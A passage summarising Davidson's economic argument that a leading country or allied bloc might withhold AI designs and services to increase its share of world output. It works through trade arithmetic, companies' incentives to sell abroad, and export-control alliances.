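Davidson thinks a country could try to outgrow the rest of the world by blocking such sales, accepting a lower income at first in exchange for a larger share of the world's future output. Suppose that with free trade the country and the rest of the world each produce 100 units. If blocking sales reduced the country's output to 90 and everyone else's to 70, its share would rise from 50 to 56 per cent, although its people would be 10 per cent poorer. If growth were very fast, as Davidson expects, the country might recover the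 lost output within months.

A government might accept that bargain, but companies have little reason to. Suppose ten companies in the leading country can each earn $1 billion by selling a design abroad, and each sale eventually costs the ten companies $3 billion in lost business, split evenly. Each company gains $1 billion from its own sale and loses only $300 million from it, so it sells. If all ten sell, each gains $1 billion and loses $3 billion. Only an agreement or a government can stop them, and one company that sells anyway may be enough to pass on the design.

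A ban on selling AI services abroad would also leave the market to foreign competitors. If American companies could not serve a German factory, it could buy from a Chinese AI supplier, which would gain the income and the experience. Withholding therefore works best when the leading country's AI is far ahead of its competitors'.

Davidson concludes that the leader would need to be unusually well coordinated and to try hard. He doubts that the United States would do this by itself, partly because excluding friendly democracies to make them poorer would offend many Americans. He thinks it would most likely happen if the United States and its allies, which already produce more than half of the world's output, extended their existing controls on AI chips against authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power could also do it. An alliance would have Dutch lithography machines, Japanese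 precision gears, South Korean memory chips and German machine tools, so it would have far more of what AI's designs need than the United States has alone. But these countries earn a great deal from selling to China, and the United States would have to persuade each of them to give up some of that income.
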